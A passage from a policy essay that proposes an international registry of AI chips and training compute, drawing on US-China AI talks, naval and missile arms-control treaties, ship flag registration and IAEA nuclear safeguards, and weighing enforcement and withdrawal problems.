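|---|---|---|---|
| Trager and colleagues | Their rules on civilian AI and how they enforce them | International AI Organization | Bans on importing goods that use the country's AI; possibly bans on sending it chips |
| Belfield | Their regulation of frontier AI | International AI Agency | No imports of advanced chips |
| Scher and colleagues | Chips, their location and use; training runs above 10²² FLOP | A technical body, and the United States and China themselves | Export controls, sanctions, visa bans and, if needed, disruption of dangerous projects |

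A registry would need the treaty's inventory and notice of transfers but not its ban on training, so governments might accept it much sooner.

### What Washington and Beijing are discussing

American and Chinese officials would both have to believe any such inventory. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) considers how far the two countries could get with verification. The Safe AI Forum published the paper on 24 November, and its twelve authors include scholars from both countries. It draws on past cooperation to examine how to turn broad goals into concrete claims that the other side can check. For a registry, such a claim might be that a given data centre performed no undeclared training run above 10²⁶ FLOP in March.

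Shih and colleagues describe three complementary approaches to verification, which they call oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based. These presumably correspond to inspections and audits, cryptographic evidence about a computation, and features built into chips or data centres. They say the methods vary in maturity, and that finding practical arrangements acceptable to both countries will take more research, testing and discussion with governments and industry. For now, they focus on how the two countries could develop verification tools that both would trust.

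The official talks are less ambitious. Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start a dialogue on AI, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Mint's *US-China AI hotline* reports that in September they agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents, with more talks to follow in November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, said on 10 November that he also expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him saying the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems".

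The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). No written statement from the meeting included the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* ("SI" is short for superintelligence, the Trump administration's preferred term for AI). Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

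The dialogue may have stalled. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from Taiwan's 聯合新聞網, gave 27 November as the date of the next round. But in early December the status of both the dialogue and the incident channel was unclear, according to Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, which cites the South China Morning Post. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

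Public accounts of the talks cover model testing, incidents and military decisions, but mention no exchange of figures on chips or training runs. The two governments argue about chips outside these talks. The American rule on remote access took effect on the day of the Shenzhen meeting, and China's commerce ministry had threatened countermeasures. Yet Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that China's account of the meeting did not mention AI chips. Sun Chenghao, a scholar at Tsinghua University, had suggested in May that separate meetings on chip exports might improve the atmosphere of the AI talks. He may well be right, but separating the two subjects leaves a compute registry without an obvious place on either agenda.

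The incident channel could still be useful practice for a shared compute registry. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thinks each government would first need a domestic system that requires large AI companies to report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on which incidents to report to each other. A registry would need the same steps in the same order. But Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, said the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most the relationship can currently bear.

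### Warships and missiles

States have exchanged inventories of strategic equipment before. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy limited the total tonnage of their battleships. The treaty named the ships each navy could keep. A government that replaced one had to tell the others when it laid the keel and finished the new ship, and give its tonnage and main dimensions. The treaty also defined a common way of measuring tonnage, much as a registry would have to define how to count FLOP.

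The five powers scrapped or cancelled dozens of ships, which their rivals could confirm because battleships are hard to hide. But the treaty provided for no inspections, and governments cheated on details. In 1936, the Italian cruiser *Gorizia* docked at Gibraltar for repairs, and the British found that it was well over the limit of 10,000 tons. The limit had also led navies to build many cruisers of almost exactly 10,000 tons. A compute threshold would probably lead developers to plan training runs just below it in the same way.

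Japan gave two years' notice in December 1934 that it would leave the Washington Naval Treaty, and its obligations ended at the end of 1936. The following year, it began building the *Yamato*, a battleship of about 64,000 tons, nearly twice the treaty's limit. When the United States, Britain and France asked in 1938 whether Japan was exceeding that limit, it refused to say. The notice period still helped those three countries, because a battleship took about four years to build. A frontier training run can take a few weeks, so a government that gave notice of leaving a compute registry could finish a great deal of training before the notice expired.

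START I, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1991, had much stronger checks. Each side declared the number and location of its long-range missiles, bombers and missile submarines, updated the figures every six months, and notified the other of many movements and changes in between. Missiles for mobile launchers carried unique identifiers. Inspectors visited declared bases at short notice and permanently monitored the gates of certain missile factories, and each side used satellites to look for anything undeclared. Both sides met the treaty's limits by the deadline of December 2001.

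The declarations made cheating easier to prove. A missile found at a place where the treaty did not allow it was a violation, whatever its purpose. The draft treaty's limit of 16 H100s would work similarly, since inspectors who found 500 chips in an undeclared warehouse would not have to work out what the chips had been computing.

START I covered a few thousand large objects, whereas a compute registry would have to track far more chips, which can be rented out by the hour. Data exchanges can also stop quickly. Russia suspended its participation in New START, the successor to START I, in February 2023 and stopped supplying data, although the treaty had three years left to run. The United States then withheld its own data. Each side still has the last full inventory and can estimate changes from it, but an inventory of AI chips would go out of date much faster.

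### Ships that choose a lenient flag

Some states could become compute havens, as some have become havens for ship registration. Every merchant ship needs a nationality, and the country whose flag it flies is responsible for supervising it, but owners can choose among flags. Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands together register more than 40% of the world's tonnage, though few of the owners live there. Owners choose such flags partly for low taxes and the freedom to hire foreign crews, and some countries have also attracted them by enforcing safety rules loosely. International law requires a "genuine link" between ship and flag but does not define the term.

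The countries that ships visit found a partial remedy. After the Liberian-flagged tanker *Amoco Cadiz* broke up off Brittany in 1978, European maritime authorities agreed to inspect foreign ships in their ports against common standards. They can detain a dangerous ship and ban one that keeps failing inspections. They also rank flags by their safety record and inspect ships from the worst ones more often, so flying a flag with a poor record delays ships and costs their owners money. Liberia and the Marshall Islands now have good records, which suggests that a country can compete for foreign owners without being especially lax.

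The remedy works only on ships that need those ports. Many of the old tankers carrying sanctioned Russian and Iranian oil avoid them, and some change flags repeatedly or falsely claim a flag.

Developers could choose lenient countries in the same way. The governments of chip-making countries can play the role of port authorities, because countries that make no chips have to import them. They could inspect more often, or deliver more slowly, where a country's registry had a poor record. The duty to report should also follow the developer, so that France could still require a report from a French company that trained a model in a lenient country. A company that also moved its headquarters would escape that rule, but it would still need chips from the countries that make them.

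### Keeping accounts of uranium

Nuclear safeguards are the closest precedent for a registry that combines company records with promises between states. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 requires its members without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards. Under the standard agreement, each state must set up a national system to account for its nuclear material. Companies that run reactors and fuel plants keep the records, and the state regularly reports to the IAEA what material has entered, left or changed form. Inspectors then compare these reports with the records and the material. In the EU, companies report to the European Commission, which reports to the IAEA. A power company therefore keeps its accounts to an international standard even though it has no agreement with the IAEA.

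This accounting can catch a false declaration, but it can't force a state to correct one. In 1992, North Korea gave the IAEA its first inventory and said it had separated a small amount of plutonium on one occasion. Chemical analysis of samples suggested that it had done so several times. When the IAEA asked to see two undeclared sites, North Korea refused, and the matter went to the UN Security Council. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

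Throughout the 1980s, IAEA inspectors checked the nuclear material Iraq had declared while Iraq worked on a secret enrichment programme, partly at the same complex they were visiting. They learned the programme's extent only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997, which gives inspectors more information and access to places where a state has declared no material, but states can decline to sign it.

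A compute registry modeled on IAEA safeguards would need access to undeclared sites from the beginning. It would also have more trouble deciding how many missing chips are too many. The IAEA counts 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough for a bomb, and that amount hardly changes. The number of chips needed to train a dangerous model falls as chips and algorithms improve, so a shortfall that was harmless one year might matter two years later.

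The five countries that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers do not have to put their military nuclear material under safeguards. A registry that exempted the United States and China in the same way would miss most of the compute it was meant to cover.

### How the layers could fit together

Companies have the data, and states have the power to search buildings and punish false entries. A combined system could give each the job it is better at:

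1. Developers, cloud providers and chip suppliers report to the registry under their contracts.
2. The registry compares the reports and asks the company to explain any gap. If the company doesn't, suppliers hold back new chips.
3. If the gap remains, the registry notifies the authorities in the country where the chips should be. They can search the site, demand records and impose a fine.
4. The other member states review how each country handles these cases. A country that keeps ignoring them loses its certificate and then its access to new chips.

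Suppose suppliers report delivering 50,000 chips to an operator that registers only 30,000. The operator says the rest are in storage but refuses to admit an auditor, so its suppliers stop further deliveries. The national authority searches the warehouse, finds 15,000 chips, sends their identifiers to the registry and fines the operator. Customs officers and inspectors in other member states can then look out for the remaining 5,000.

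The authority had a particular reason to go to the warehouse only because of the registry, and it could not have gone inside and continued the case without the state.

States would also have to limit their own powers. Each state would promise to let companies send their reports abroad, not to order false entries, and to use the records only for agreed purposes. Each state would also declare one total for its exempt military chips. The registry could keep a full copy of its data in escrow in a second country, so that a court order like the one that froze AFRINIC's bank accounts would not stop its work everywhere.

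National laws that obliged chip suppliers to refuse unregistered customers would also greatly reduce the antitrust risk of a joint refusal.

### Would states accept it, and would it work?

Private contracts would be useful even if states are willing to legislate. They could start before a treaty exists and could reach customers in countries that never join. They would also settle essential details, such as the format of a monthly report, before governments had to negotiate them. A statute can impose the same duty on a cloud provider with better penalties, so once most countries had passed suitable laws, the contracts would mainly matter in countries without them.

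The United States and China, the two most important governments here, show little sign of wanting a compute registry. Trump said in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation". Gao Wen, who advises the Chinese government on AI strategy, told a forum in Hong Kong that "development is paramount". Both were talking about restraints on AI, not reporting duties. The US government already collects much of the information a registry would hold through its export rules, but neither government has offered to share such information with its rival.

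A registry could begin without China. Epoch AI's central estimates of chip smuggling imply that China has roughly 9% of the world's AI compute, and the other 91% would be well worth recording. But the American government might refuse to disclose its companies' compute while China disclosed nothing, even if most of the registry's benefit came from knowing what those companies were doing.

Officials may also worry that declarations would help an enemy choose targets. START I gave each side the locations of the other's missiles, but many of those were in hardened silos or on submarines at sea, whereas a data centre is a large, fragile building with an obvious power supply. Satellites already reveal the biggest sites, though, so listing their addresses would add little risk. States need not exchange details of security or models.

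A harder problem is that the state responsible for investigating a gap may have caused it. A government that hid 50,000 chips in a military laboratory would be unlikely to send inspectors to find them. Other members would have to rely on suppliers' records, satellites, spies and a right to inspect undeclared sites, though the government could still refuse to let inspectors in. The registry would be most useful for chips bought after it began. If every foreign supplier reported its sales, a government would find it difficult to hide a large new purchase from abroad, although China could still supply a secret site from its own factories.

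Withdrawal would also be difficult to deter. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice, and in 90 days a site the size of Colossus 2 could perform about 4.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP, enough for 46 training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP each. The remaining members could stop chip deliveries on the day a country gave notice instead of the day it left. That would slow the growth of a country that imports its chips, but the chips it already had would keep working.

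The chip-making countries would have to be willing to apply that sanction, and the most important of them is the United States. If the United States left, the others could hardly punish it by withholding American chips. The Netherlands and Taiwan could in theory withhold lithography machines and chip manufacturing, but they depend on the United States for much of their security and would be very unlikely to try. An American withdrawal would probably end the system, as it would a purely private one.
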